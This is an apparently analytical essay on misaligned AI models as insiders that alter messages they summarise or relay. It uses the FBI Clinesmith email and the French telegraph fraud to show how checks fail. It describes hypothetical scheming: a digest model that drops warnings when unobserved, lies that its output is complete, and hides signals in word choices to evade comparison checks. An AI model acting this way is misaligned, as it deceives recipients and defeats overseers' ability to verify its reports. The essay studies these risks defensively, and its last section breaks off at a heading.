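# Misaligned AI as an insider who alters colleagues' messages

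## Insiders, relays and misaligned models

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's information, systems or people will use that access to harm it. Governments and companies have long worried about employees who leak documents, sell secrets or wreck equipment. More recently, some security researchers have applied the idea to AI models, because organisations now give models access they once gave only to staff.

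A misaligned model with an insider's access can do damage without stealing anything. Much of the work that organisations give to AI involves passing on what other people wrote, such as summarising a report or tidying up a draft. Readers usually assume the result is a fair account of what the author said. If the model changes the meaning, the reader acts on something the author never said, and neither of them may notice.

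### An author, a relay and a recipient

The simplest case has three parties. An author writes a message. A relay passes it on, either word for word or in a new version. A recipient reads what the relay delivers and acts on it without seeing the original.

Suppose a maintenance engineer writes that a pump can run until Friday provided the pressure stays below six bar. The plant manager has forty such notes and reads a digest of them, where this one appears as "pump can run until Friday". The manager runs the pump at eight bar, thinking the engineer cleared it, while the engineer thinks the warning got through. Both acted reasonably on the information they had.

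An alteration is a change by the relay that makes the recipient believe the author said something they did not. Dropping the pressure limit is an alteration, but correcting the engineer's spelling is not. Many cases in between are harder to classify.

Only the relay sees both the message the engineer sent and the version the manager received, so nobody else will notice a difference unless the engineer and manager talk or somebody looks up the original. Having the manager read every original would solve the problem but defeat the purpose of the digest.

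Intelligence services routinely work this way. In *ai and expertise*, a CIA counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and military planners cannot inspect an enemy's missile in person, so they rely on officers to collect and interpret the information. Real chains usually have more than three parties. A source talks to a case officer, the case officer files a report, and an analyst turns the report into an assessment for a minister. Each handover has the same structure as the three-party case, and a model could handle any of them.

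### Who counts as an insider

In October 2011, in response to WikiLeaks' release of thousands of classified documents, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programmes and created an interagency National Insider Threat Task Force to write the rules. The resulting national policy, which appears in the task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to a government resource, which can mean people, buildings and equipment as well as information and networks. It defines the insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. Agencies still follow this policy and its twenty-six minimum standards, and the task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet them.

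The word "unwittingly" means that an insider needs no malice and need not even know that anything is wrong. In a fact sheet on its mission, the National Insider Threat Task Force gives the example of an employee whom an adversary tricks into serving the adversary's aims. An organisation can therefore ask what a model's access would allow it to damage without first settling whether a model can know or intend anything.

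In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, who works on protective security at Coventry University, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute define insiders by trust instead. An organisation trusts people by giving them access to things it values, and a human insider is "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Martin and Mercer argue that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". They treat intention as a matter of degree, so insiders range from people who know exactly what they are doing to people who have no idea. The Task Force's fact sheet also allows for unwitting betrayal, describing an insider as someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly" an authorised access.

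The government definition covers only persons, and only harm to one country's security. Martin and Mercer drop both limits and add the organisation's decision to rely on the insider. This suits a relay well, since the plant manager reads the digest out of trust in it. Together, the two definitions describe an insider as someone or something with legitimate access that uses it, knowingly or not, in ways that harm the organisation. Security writers disagree about how well the label fits a model, but this combined definition can include one.

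### Misalignment and scheming

Access could let a model do harm, and misalignment is one reason it might. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, uses the word for a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. The developers who build a model and the deployers who put it to use may want different things, so a model could do exactly what its developer intended and still work against the agency that deployed it.

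*Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as covert misalignment, meaning that the system conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. A misaligned model that hides nothing is not scheming. The paper calls its behaviour "scheming-related", a looser category for behaviour that resembles scheming or may lead to it.

The pump digest shows the difference between misalignment and scheming. A digest model trained on ratings from readers who liked short, reassuring summaries might come to favour reassurance over accuracy and leave out warnings. If it does this in every digest, keeps the originals attached, and gives a full list of the omissions to anyone who asks, it is misaligned but not scheming. A model that leaves out warnings only when the manager is unlikely to open the original, and assures anyone who asks that the digest is complete, is scheming. Both models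 leave the manager with the same false belief about the pump, but a colleague who checks a handful of digests against the originals will soon catch the first and could easily miss the second.

A model with no unintended goal can have the same effect by mistake, for example by dropping the pressure limit while shortening the note. Pistillo and colleagues count mistakes as a source of insider risk. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, prefers to separate the two, and treats a model that invents a bad answer as an accuracy problem. The "wittingly or unwittingly" wording covers mistakes, so a relay can be an insider threat without being misaligned. A misaligned model that has no access to anything, however, is not an insider.

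One argument that capable misaligned models will tend to scheme appears in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), another policy memorandum. It calls scheming a "convergent strategy" because avoiding detection helps a model reach whatever unintended goal it has. This argument is about what would be useful to such a model, and it gives no estimate of how many models are misaligned or how many could hide it. It applies with some force to relays, because an altered message works only while the recipient believes it, whereas a leaked document does its damage even if the owner discovers the leak an hour later. A model that wanted the manager to believe something false would therefore have to conceal the change.

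### Secrecy and integrity

Insider-threat policy developed around keeping secrets, which means keeping information from people who should not have it. The 2011 order covers sharing and safeguarding classified information, and the national policy defines classified information by its need for protection against unauthorised disclosure.

Integrity is a different property: that nobody has changed the information without authority. Either can fail while the other holds. A spy who photographs a diplomatic cable and puts it back in the file has broken its secrecy and left its integrity alone. A clerk who rewrites the cable and delivers it to the right minister has done the opposite. (Martin and Mercer also write about integrity, but they mean the ethical kind, which is a quality of persons. A thoroughly honest clerk can still garble a cable.)

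In the pump case nothing leaks, since everyone who read the engineer's note had a right to read it and no file left the plant. The model was supposed to open the notes and write a digest, so a log of who opened which file would look normal. The words "without authority" are also harder to apply here. Any edit to a locked record is a violation because nobody has permission to edit it, whereas a summarising model has permission to write new text. The manager authorised the model to shorten the notes but not to change what they meant, and only someone who reads both the notes and the digest can tell whether the meaning changed.

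The national policy could be read to cover harm from altered messages, though its definition of insider threat does not mention altered information. Besides espionage and unauthorised disclosure, the policy lists the "loss or degradation" of a department's resources or capabilities, and a department that cannot rely on its own reports has arguably lost a capability.

Graves, who chairs intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, comes closest to making the integrity point about AI. A model that prepares material for an analyst chooses which reports go into the summary and which links between them deserve notice, so some of the evidence may be out of sight before the analyst starts to think. Such a model, Graves writes, "does not have to steal secrets or betray a country to matter". Graves compares it to Kim Philby, the MI6 officer who spied for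 the Soviet Union for decades and rose to run the section that worked against it. Philby passed on secrets, but he also worked where the British and American services formed their picture of the Soviet Union. The argument rests on analogy, and Graves offers no case in which a deployed model bent an intelligence estimate. It does establish that the position is powerful, whatever the holder's motives.

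Graves also explains why the damage is hard to repair. After a leak, an agency still has the true document and needs to find out who else has it, whereas after an alteration it needs to find every judgment that drew on the false version and decide which ones to reopen. The developer can patch the model but cannot recall an estimate that officials have already acted on.

### Where models already act as relays

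The most familiar example is an assistant that summarises email. A colleague sends six paragraphs, the assistant shows two lines at the top of the inbox, and the reader replies to the two lines. The original is one click away, but a reader who opens it every time gets little benefit from the assistant. Martin and Mercer list summarising documents, transcribing interviews and translating among the jobs that AI tools already do. In each of these jobs, a person relies on a model to learn what someone else said or wrote.

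The US military has given almost its entire workforce access to AI models. In December 2025, the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) opened the GenAI.mil platform to service members, civilian staff and contractors. The platform first offered Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that 3 million people can use them.

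Counts of actual GenAI.mil users vary with the date and the official. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gave 1.5 million in June. An undated Department of War page gives more than 1.6 million. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the highest figure. The September figures conflict, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Either Mazol's number was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. By any of these counts, at least half of the workforce has tried the platform.

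Headcounts do not show how many of those people use a model as a relay, since some will be writing code or looking up regulations. Hale's report is more relevant because it describes Pentagon officials using GenAI.mil to generate reports for Congress. The legislators read the model's version of what the department's staff know and have written down.

The Department of War already runs some models on classified networks, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and Mazol said that it plans to spread the most advanced ones across its secret and top-secret networks. Personnel have also used GenAI.mil to build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Harper cites an official count of 100,000 agents from earlier in 2026, and the department's own page lists hundreds of thousands.

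On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans for AI "coworkers" that would sit inside the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the AI "will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity" and compare drafts with the agency's standards of tradecraft. Key judgments are the main conclusions at the head of an intelligence assessment, and a busy official may read nothing else. Editing them for clarity can change what the analyst said, for example by cutting "we have low confidence that", a clumsy phrase of the kind editors like to trim.

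Ellis also said that the AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them. The coworkers were a plan for the coming years, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year timeline for building them into every analytic platform. An analyst who reviews the edited draft before it goes out knows the original and can catch a change, but no one makes this check if the draft goes straight to the reader.

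The agency has already gone further in at least one case. Ellis said it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor describes the report as written without human involvement. No analyst wrote a draft that could be compared with the finished text. If such a report draws on cables from the field, the officers who filed them are its authors in the three-party sense, and they may never see how the model used their words.

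## Two human cases: an altered FBI email and a corrupted telegraph line

An AI coworker that edits an analyst's key judgments would be doing a job that people have long done for one another and sometimes abused. Two documented cases show how. In June 2017 an FBI lawyer added four words to another official's email before forwarding it to a colleague. In the 1830s French telegraph operators put deliberate errors into government messages so that two speculators in Bordeaux could learn which way the Paris market had moved.

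### A question about Carter Page

In early summer 2017 the FBI was preparing to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in national security cases, to renew its surveillance of an American named Carter Page. An FBI agent has to swear to the facts in such an application. The agent in this case was a supervisor who had sworn to two earlier renewals. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls him "SSA 2" in its December 2019 review of the applications.

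That spring, Page had told interviewers that he had helped American intelligence agencies. The supervisor wanted a definite answer before he signed. If another agency had been sending Page to talk to Russian intelligence officers, the contacts that made him look suspicious might have an innocent explanation, and the court would need to know.

A lawyer in the FBI's Office of General Counsel, who handled the team's questions to the other agency, was responsible for finding out. The U.S. Department of Justice named him as Kevin Clinesmith in a 2020 press release, *FBI Attorney Admits Altering Email Used for FISA Application*.

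On 15 June Clinesmith emailed the agency's liaison officer to say that Page might be one of the agency's sources and that the FBI would have to disclose this to the court. He asked whether Page was "a source in any capacity", and what the agency meant by a two-letter code it used for people like Page.

The liaison answered the same day. She explained that the agency used the code to mask the names of Americans "when they provide reporting to us". As she recalled, Page "was or is" one of these people, but she pointed Clinesmith to a list of documents for the details. She also offered to draft a formal definition for the court.

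The FBI already had those documents. One was a memorandum from August 2016, which the FBI had held for ten months. It contained the answer to the supervisor's question: the agency had approved Page for "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013.

### Three true copies and a false one

Clinesmith forwarded the liaison's reply that day, unchanged and without comment, to an agent on the case and a second supervisor. The next morning he spoke by phone for about 28 minutes with a lawyer at the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence, which prepares these applications, and forwarded the reply to him too. The reply was again unchanged, but Clinesmith left out his own email containing the questions. The Justice Department lawyer wrote back that he thought they were good and need not take the matter further.

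On 19 June the supervisor and Clinesmith exchanged instant messages for less than nine minutes. The supervisor asked whether there was any news, and Clinesmith told him that Page "was never a source" and that the other agency had "confirmed explicitly" that he was not. Surprised, the supervisor replied that the team had thought otherwise "based on the writing" and that he would read it again. He then asked whether they had the answer in writing, and Clinesmith said he would forward it.

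The supervisor received what looked like the liaison's reply of 15 June. In the original, she recalled that Page was or is someone with the two-letter code, but said the documents would explain the details. In the supervisor's copy, the words "and not a 'source'" appeared right after the code. The email with Clinesmith's questions was also missing.

Ten days later the supervisor signed the application and submitted it to the court. It did not mention Page's history with the other agency.

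### Why the supervisor believed it

The supervisor had been fairly careful. He noticed that Clinesmith's answer did not fit what he had read, and he asked for written proof in the other agency's own words. He told the Inspector General's investigators that a spoken assurance from the liaison, passed on by Clinesmith, would not have satisfied him.

But the written proof also came through Clinesmith, so it was not an independent source, even though a document can feel like one. The supervisor was checking Clinesmith's claim against an email that Clinesmith had just edited to agree with it. The supervisor would have had to write to the liaison himself, or go back to the August 2016 memorandum, to get an answer that had not come through Clinesmith.

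The forwarded email's header also misled the supervisor. It showed that Clinesmith had sent the liaison's reply to the Justice Department lawyer on 16 June, but that lawyer had seen a version without the four words. The supervisor assumed they had both read the same text, and was reassured that a lawyer outside the FBI had seen it and decided that the application needed no footnote about Page. Giving recipients different versions of what each takes to be the same message is called equivocation, and computer scientists have studied it as a formal problem.

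The supervisor nearly exposed the difference between the copies by accident. He asked whether he could forward the email to the agents working on the case. Clinesmith said yes, but added that he had already sent it to them. He had sent them the unaltered version. If the supervisor had forwarded his copy anyway, the agents would have had both versions, though they would still have needed a reason to compare two emails that appeared to be the same.

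The altered email also left out the question the liaison was answering. A reader who sees "Is Page a source in any capacity?" above her reply can tell that her explanation of the code means yes, but without the question, the reply reads like a note on terminology. When investigators showed the liaison the altered email, she said that the omission removed context a reader needed to understand her answer, and that the omission and the added words together made the email misleading.

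The Justice Department lawyer's copy suggests that an omission might be enough to mislead a colleague. He received the liaison's exact words, without the question they answered, and was satisfied. How much the omission contributed is unclear, because he had also just spent half an hour on the phone with Clinesmith and later remembered neither the call nor the email. When investigators showed him the instant messages in which Clinesmith described Page as a "subsource", he said hearing the word at the time would have made him want to dig further.

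The supervisor called the four words the most important part of the email and said that he would have asked for clarification without them. He said this long after the event, when he had reason to stress how far he had relied on somebody else, but his messages at the time support his account. He had doubts, asked for something in writing, and stopped asking when he got it.

### What the investigators found

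Unlike any recipient, the Inspector General's investigators had both the liaison's original email and the copies that Clinesmith had forwarded, so they could find the change simply by reading them. They also had the instant messages and the FBI's telephone records, and they interviewed everyone in the chain.

The liaison told them that she would not have written "not a 'source'". She said that her agency does "not call them sources" and that the phrase contradicted the two-letter code beside it, which indicates that a person is providing information to the agency. The edited sentence made no sense to her, but the supervisor, who worked for a different organisation with a different vocabulary, found it the clearest sentence in the email. A forged phrase may be obvious only to its supposed author, who seldom sees the delivered version.

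Clinesmith at first told investigators that he was not certain how the change had happened, but later acknowledged that he had made it. He said that it matched his understanding of what the liaison had told him in telephone conversations, and that he had not read the documents she listed. By "source" he meant a recruited agent, and he believed that Page was only someone a real source had mentioned in passing.

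The liaison disagreed with nearly all of this. She did not recall discussing the matter by telephone, and said she would not have given a firm answer without the documents in front of her. She said her email had meant that Page had reported directly to her agency and had been, in the FBI's terms, a source, which was the opposite of what Clinesmith took from it. That was why she had offered to help with the wording for the court.

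Even if Clinesmith sincerely believed what he inserted, he still altered the message, because the supervisor came away believing that the liaison had written something she had not. Clinesmith could easily have forwarded the email unchanged and added a line giving his own reading. The supervisor would then have known that the conclusion was Clinesmith's and, by the supervisor's own account, would have kept asking. Clinesmith instead presented his interpretation as the other agency's statement. A model that sincerely "clarifies" an ambiguous sentence in a summary likewise presents its own guess as the original author's statement.

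In August 2020 Clinesmith pleaded guilty to one count of making a false statement, an offense with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In January 2021 Judge James Boasberg sentenced him to twelve months of probation and 400 hours of community service.

### A telegraph whose operators could not read it

The telegraph operators had a much narrower job than Clinesmith. In *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, the economist Alexander Field (1994) describes a network that France began building during the Revolution, long before electric telegraphs. By the 1840s it had more than 530 stations, most of them towers or hilltop posts eight to ten kilometres apart. Each had a long beam on top, with a shorter arm hinged at either end. One or two operators moved the beam and arms from below, and the operators at the next station read the positions through a telescope.

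The network sent its messages in code. The apparatus could take 98 positions, 92 of which were used for text. A codebook had 92 pages with 92 entries on each, so two signals, one for the page and one for the line, could pick out any of 8,464 words and phrases. The operators did not have the codebooks. They knew a few control signals, such as those for a break or a delay because of fog, and copied the rest without understanding them.

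Governments used this system for war, diplomacy and administration, and kept private business off it. Its inventor, Claude Chappe, proposed using it for commercial news, but the state accepted only his idea of sending the national lottery results. It wanted the results to arrive quickly because, until they reached a provincial town, local speculators could keep taking bets after the official office had closed.

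Bond prices in Bordeaux followed those in Paris, and ordinary mail took days to arrive, so a trader who heard the Paris prices early could buy before a rise or sell before a fall. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Visual Telegraph*, a 2017 article on the history blog Parisian Fields, François Blanc and his brother bribed operators on the telegraph line between the two cities to add "typos" to passing messages. The errors showed which way the Paris market had gone. (Accounts differ on whether the brother was Louis or Joseph.)

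The operators were probably cheap to bribe. They earned about as much as a building labourer, according to *Chappe telegraph*, an online encyclopaedia article.

### How the stations checked one another

The network had a good procedure for catching mistakes. Suppose station A is passing a signal to station B, which will pass it on to station C. The operator at A sets the two short arms while the main beam is at a slant, which marks the signal as provisional. The operator at B copies the arms. The operator at A watches through the telescope and, when B's copy is right, swings A's main beam to vertical or horizontal, which makes the signal final. The operator at B then does the same with C, and so on down the line.

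In *The Early History of Data Networks* (1995), quoted in History of Information's *The Optical Telegraph*, Gerard Holzmann and Björn Pehrson write that the operator at A has to set an error signal if B's copy is wrong. Field cites an estimate that setting and confirming one signal took about twenty seconds.

The procedure works well against an operator who misreads an arm or is half asleep, but it is weaker against an operator at B who wants to send something false. C copies the false signal exactly, and the operator at B confirms that the copy is correct. Every later station also passes the check, because each operator compares a neighbour's signal only with his own and never with what Paris sent, so the checks keep the false signal intact down the rest of the line.

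Only the operator at A can see that B is showing a signal A did not send. The Blancs therefore had to corrupt A's operator too, make the false signal look harmless to that operator, or insert it where the operator could not compare it with the signal A had sent.

Field gives the scandal one sentence and does not explain how the errors got through. In popular retellings, the bribed operator sent a false signal and then a second signal telling everyone to disregard it. Field lists a signal for cancelling the previous one among the controls in the network's first code, so this method is consistent with the equipment. An honest operator watching from the previous station would have seen a colleague make a mistake and correct it. At the far end, the officials with the codebook would have removed the cancelled signal and read the message as its author wrote it. But an accomplice in Bordeaux, watching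 the last tower through a telescope as anyone in town could, would have seen the false signal.

The accomplice did not need the government's codebook, because the Blancs could choose their own meanings. Each of the 92 text signals could carry about 6.5 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The Blancs needed only one bit a day, the answer to "Up or down?"

It also mattered where the operator inserted the error. Field, following an earlier historian, notes that staff at a few larger "divisional" stations decoded each message and encoded it again before sending it on, which would have removed a cancelled signal. The Blancs would therefore have wanted their errors to enter after the last of these stations before Bordeaux, and they needed a way to get the market news to that point. NordVPN's *How the world's first "cyberattack" looked 200 years ago*, a post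 on the software company's blog, describes an accomplice in Paris who sent parcels of clothing to Tours, about halfway to Bordeaux, whenever the market moved significantly. The telegraph then carried the news the rest of the way. The post is weak evidence for the parcels, but some such arrangement must have existed, since the operators had no other way of knowing what the market had done.

The secrecy of the code probably helped the fraud. The code was meant to keep government business from a thousand or so poorly paid operators, but it also prevented them from noticing when a message stopped making sense. A clerk copying an ordinary letter might query a word that did not belong, while these operators had no basis for thinking one shape more out of place than another.

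### How the fraud came out

The checking procedure does not seem to have exposed the Blancs. As the story is usually told, one of the corrupt operators fell ill and explained the scheme to a friend, hoping the friend would take over, but the friend reported it. This story also comes from popular accounts and deserves less confidence than Field's description of how the stations worked.

Once the authorities had a suspect, they had plenty to examine. The court papers include lists of errors made by an operator named Guibout and a set of signals found in a search of his house. Accounts differ on how much the network itself recorded. Holzmann and Pehrson describe operators drawing every signal in a logbook, while according to the historian whom Field follows, only the divisional stations kept written records. Either kind of record would be more useful after a tip than before one, because an inspector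 reading a log full of corrected errors would see a careless operator unless he had some reason to compare the dates of the errors with the movements of the Paris market.

The dates of the affair are uncertain. Field places the scandal in 1834 and reports that the government afterward shut down a private telegraph line that carried market prices between Paris and Rouen. The article *Chappe telegraph* says the Blancs used the network until 1836, which fits better with a legal newspaper's coverage of the case that winter. The court tried the brothers but did not punish them because, as Parisian Fields explains, they had broken no existing law. In 1837 a French law made the telegraph a government monopoly.

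### A changed meaning and a hidden signal

Clinesmith and the bribed telegraph operators all had permission to handle the messages they tampered with, and in both cases the safeguard relied on the person it was meant to check. The supervisor asked for written proof and received it from Clinesmith. The stations further down the telegraph line compared their signals with those the corrupt operator had sent.

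Clinesmith changed what the email meant to the supervisor who received it, and the deception worked only if the supervisor believed the new words. The telegraph operators, however, did not care what officials in Bordeaux believed. If the popular account is right, the officials received exactly what Paris had sent, so the errors did not alter the message they received. Other bond traders lost money, though they never saw the messages.

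The telegraph operators could hardly have done what Clinesmith did. To make a false statement in an official's name, someone relaying a message has to understand it and have some idea of what the recipient hopes to read. An operator without a codebook could spoil or mark a dispatch but could not write a convincing lie into it. Alexandre Dumas recognized this difficulty in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, written a few years after the Blanc affair. His hero bribes an operator to send false political news that ruins a banker, but the hero has to supply the signals himself.

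Preventing the relay from understanding messages therefore protects against changed meanings, though not against hidden signals. Organisations cannot use this protection with a model that summarises or edits, because the model has to understand a text in order to shorten it. Like Clinesmith, such a model can change what a message means. It also has far more room for hidden signals than the telegraph operators had. They had to disguise their signals as mistakes, which could be counted. A model rewords almost every sentence as part of its normal work, and a choice between "large" and "big" does not look like an error.

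The two kinds of tampering also call for different checks. Anyone who compared the supervisor's email with one of the three true copies would have quickly found the four extra words, without needing to know why they were there. Comparing the dispatch written in Paris with the one read in Bordeaux would have revealed nothing. An investigator would have had to examine the cancelled signals, which everyone else had good reason to ignore, and guess that they were connected to bond prices.

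Neither case shows how often people who relay messages alter them, because, as with espionage, the record contains only those who were caught. The FBI alteration was discovered because an outside review reached the emails two years later, and the telegraph scheme, if the story is true, because of whom a sick man chose to confide in. Someone who made one small change to a message that nobody had reason to look up again would not appear in the record.

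## What counts as altering a message

Clinesmith plainly changed what a colleague appeared to have said when he added four words to her email. People who use a model to summarise or edit want most of the changes it makes, so an organisation worried about such a model needs a way to tell the harmful changes from the rest.

### Changed words and changed beliefs

Whether a change counts as an alteration depends on what it leads the recipient to believe the author said. A simpler definition would count any change of wording, which a computer can detect by comparing the two texts, without anyone having to judge what the recipient believed. The simpler definition is probably better for signed contracts, which nobody passing them on has permission to change.

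For most office messages, defining alteration as any change in wording flags harmless changes and misses harmful ones. Every summary and translation would count as an alteration, so a manager who asked for a digest of forty notes would get an alarm for each one. An AI relaying messages can also mislead without changing a word. If it delivers the reply "Yes, that's fine by me" beneath a different question, the author appears to agree to something she never considered.

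The definition by effect takes more work to apply because it requires finding out what the author meant and what the recipient understood. Recipients also misread faithful copies, which is not the relay's fault. A fair comparison is therefore between what a recipient understood from the delivered version and what the same person would have understood from the original.

### Six ways to alter one message

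Suppose Ana, who runs payroll, writes to the finance director and to Raj, the head of IT: "The new payroll system will probably be ready by 1 May. Two of the five test runs failed. Please keep the old one running until I confirm." A relay handles the message before either of them reads it.

| Form | What the relay does | What a reader wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds "The supplier has approved the switch" | Ana reported the supplier's approval |
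| Omission | Leaves out the request to keep the old system running | Ana was only passing on news |
| Change of emphasis or certainty | Turns "will probably be ready" into "will be ready" | Ana promised the date |
| False attribution | Tells the director that the forecast came from Raj | Raj made the forecast |
| Delay | Holds the message for three weeks and puts a new date on it | The forecast is Ana's current view |
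| Equivocation | Sends the director the full text and Raj a copy without the request | The director thinks Raj has the request too |

Changes in certainty can be very small. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies the errors that models make when they summarise conversations, which include exaggerating, rewriting a question as a statement, and presenting a speaker's claim as fact. An example of the last error is writing "The system will be ready by 1 May" instead of "Ana expects the system to be ready by 1 May", because the director can no longer see whose judgment it is.

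Delay is a borderline case. If the message arrives late but with its true date, the director may already have switched off the old system, but has no false belief about what Ana said. The relay has failed at its job without altering anything. Delay becomes alteration when the director mistakes an old message for Ana's current view, either because the relay changed the date or because it is holding back a later message in which Ana changed her mind.

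With equivocation, each copy may look acceptable by itself. Someone who compared Raj's copy with the original might accept it as a short version for a busy person. The director is wrong about what Raj received, and nobody will discover this unless someone compares the two copies or the director and Raj talk.

### Editing, summary, translation and error

An employee can change her own message or let someone else change it. If an assistant rewrites her draft and she reads and sends the result, the new text is what she said, even if little of her original wording is left. Only she can give that permission. Her director can ask for a shorter version, and the company can install software to produce it, but neither can decide that she said something else.

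Readers know that an honest summary leaves things out. The summary "Payroll switch likely by 1 May; keep the old system on until Ana confirms" omits the failed tests, but it doesn't lead the director to believe anything about Ana's message that Ana would dispute.

Summaries also add information. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that human writers more often add background on purpose, while models more often make the extra material up. A checker who accepts only what appears in the source will reject both kinds of addition, and one who looks claims up elsewhere will accept the true ones. Neither check shows whether readers will attribute the addition to the original message's author. The summary "Ana warns that 1 May is a public holiday" could be correct about the holiday even if Ana gave no such warning.

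Translating a message well doesn't count as altering it, because the meaning stays the same even though every word is replaced. A poor translation can change the meaning a great deal, and small losses add up over repeated translations. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a procedure in which models repeatedly translate a document through a series of languages and back into the original one, and the content drifts from the original.

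The word "error" describes how a change came about, not what it did to the message. A relay that mistypes "payroll" has made an error but hasn't altered the message. If it accidentally changes 1 May to 11 May, it has altered the message just as much as if it had done so on purpose. An organisation can treat accidental and deliberate changes alike when repairing the damage, but not when deciding whether to trust the relay again.

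### Hard cases

**A summary that drops a caveat.** Whether this alters the message depends largely on the caveat's purpose. A summary could omit Ana's sentence about the failed tests with little loss if it kept "probably", but omitting "until I confirm" would leave the director to guess when to switch.

Many scientific caveats cannot be dropped without changing the message, since a treatment that worked for the patients in one trial may not work for everybody. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and found that the models often left out details that limited a study's conclusions. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific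 studies and gloss over critical details*, models asked to be accurate overgeneralised twice as often as models asked for a simple summary. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates, but they do show that a model can drop a caveat while following an instruction to be accurate.

An assistant asked to soften a message's tone may also change its meaning. Suppose Ana's draft says that whoever turns off the old system can explain it to four hundred unpaid people, and she asks an assistant to make it politer. "Please keep the old one running" does what she asked. "You may want to keep the old one running" turns her instruction into a suggestion, which she did not ask for. Sending that version without showing her counts as altering her message, but if she reads it and sends it anyway, it becomes her own.

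Asking for a light edit does not reliably produce one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready but removed the "perhaps". The new sentence reverses the student's reason and no longer makes much sense, but a tired author could easily miss that.

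Silently correcting a fact in a message counts as altering it, even if the author would have welcomed the correction. Suppose Ana writes "1 May", but her own project plan says 1 June. The AI relaying her message to the director has the plan and changes the date to match. The director now falsely believes that Ana wrote June. The change is helpful only if the AI is right, and Ana, who could say whether it is, has not seen the new version. The AI could instead write "Ana says 1 May; her project plan says 1 June", which helps the director just as much without creating a false belief. Silent spelling corrections don't count as alterations because nobody relies on Ana's spelling.

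Attributing a true statement to the wrong person counts as altering a message. People use a statement's source to decide how far to believe it and whom to hold responsible, so a false source does harm even when the statement is true. Suppose the relay tells the director that, according to Raj in IT, two of the five test runs failed. They did fail, but Raj has never looked at the tests. The director now thinks that IT has examined the failures, and on hearing about them again from Ana will think two people have confirmed them when only Ana has. If payroll later breaks down, the director will ask why Raj saw the problem and did nothing.

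### Selection and framing

By choosing which of forty notes to mention, a model can mislead its reader while reporting every chosen note correctly.

Graves argues that this kind of influence can matter more than theft, because the most dangerous insider is sometimes the one an agency trusts to help interpret its information. Kim Philby, Graves's main example, also served in Washington as MI6's chief liaison to American intelligence. He could see what his own service suspected, what its partners believed, which sources mattered and where doubts were emerging.

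Graves's other example is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Israeli intelligence had reports of both countries' preparations, but it also had a settled assumption, known as the "conceptzia", that Egypt would not attack before achieving air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. This assumption made the warnings look less important than they were. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, treated it as a central cause.

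Graves does not identify a particular assessment that Philby slanted. The damage in 1973 was clear, but Graves's account of it involves no traitor, only analysts whose mistaken assumption led them to misjudge warnings they already had. That failure shows how much harm a mistaken assumption can do, but not that a relay could introduce one. It would be easier for a relay to reinforce an existing assumption by repeatedly leaving out reports that contradicted it.

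Framing, or choosing what to stress, is one of the six forms of alteration in the table when it happens within a single message. When it happens across messages from several authors, it is usually a separate harm. Suppose ten people write to the director about the payroll switch, and the digest accurately quotes the three optimists and leaves Ana out. The director is misled about the state of the project, though not about what those three people said. If the digest instead says "the team expects to switch on 1 May", that is false attribution, because Ana did not express that confidence.

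Misquotation and slanted selection need different checks. Comparing each quotation with its original will reveal a misquotation. To find a slanted selection, someone has to read what the digest left out and judge what it should have included, and honest colleagues will often disagree about that.

Models can also reframe a subject without favouring a side. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of a hundred handovers, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash at every step. They told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data, each as something that some people believe. By the end of the chain, fewer than one of the three views survived on average. The texts had shifted towards a general framework for thinking about the issue, and only 59% still acknowledged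 that every approach involves trade-offs. Open advocacy stayed low throughout, but a reader of the final version would have little idea that people disagree.

### How often models change what they handle

Measured rates of unintended change run from almost nothing to most of a text, and much of the difference comes from the task.

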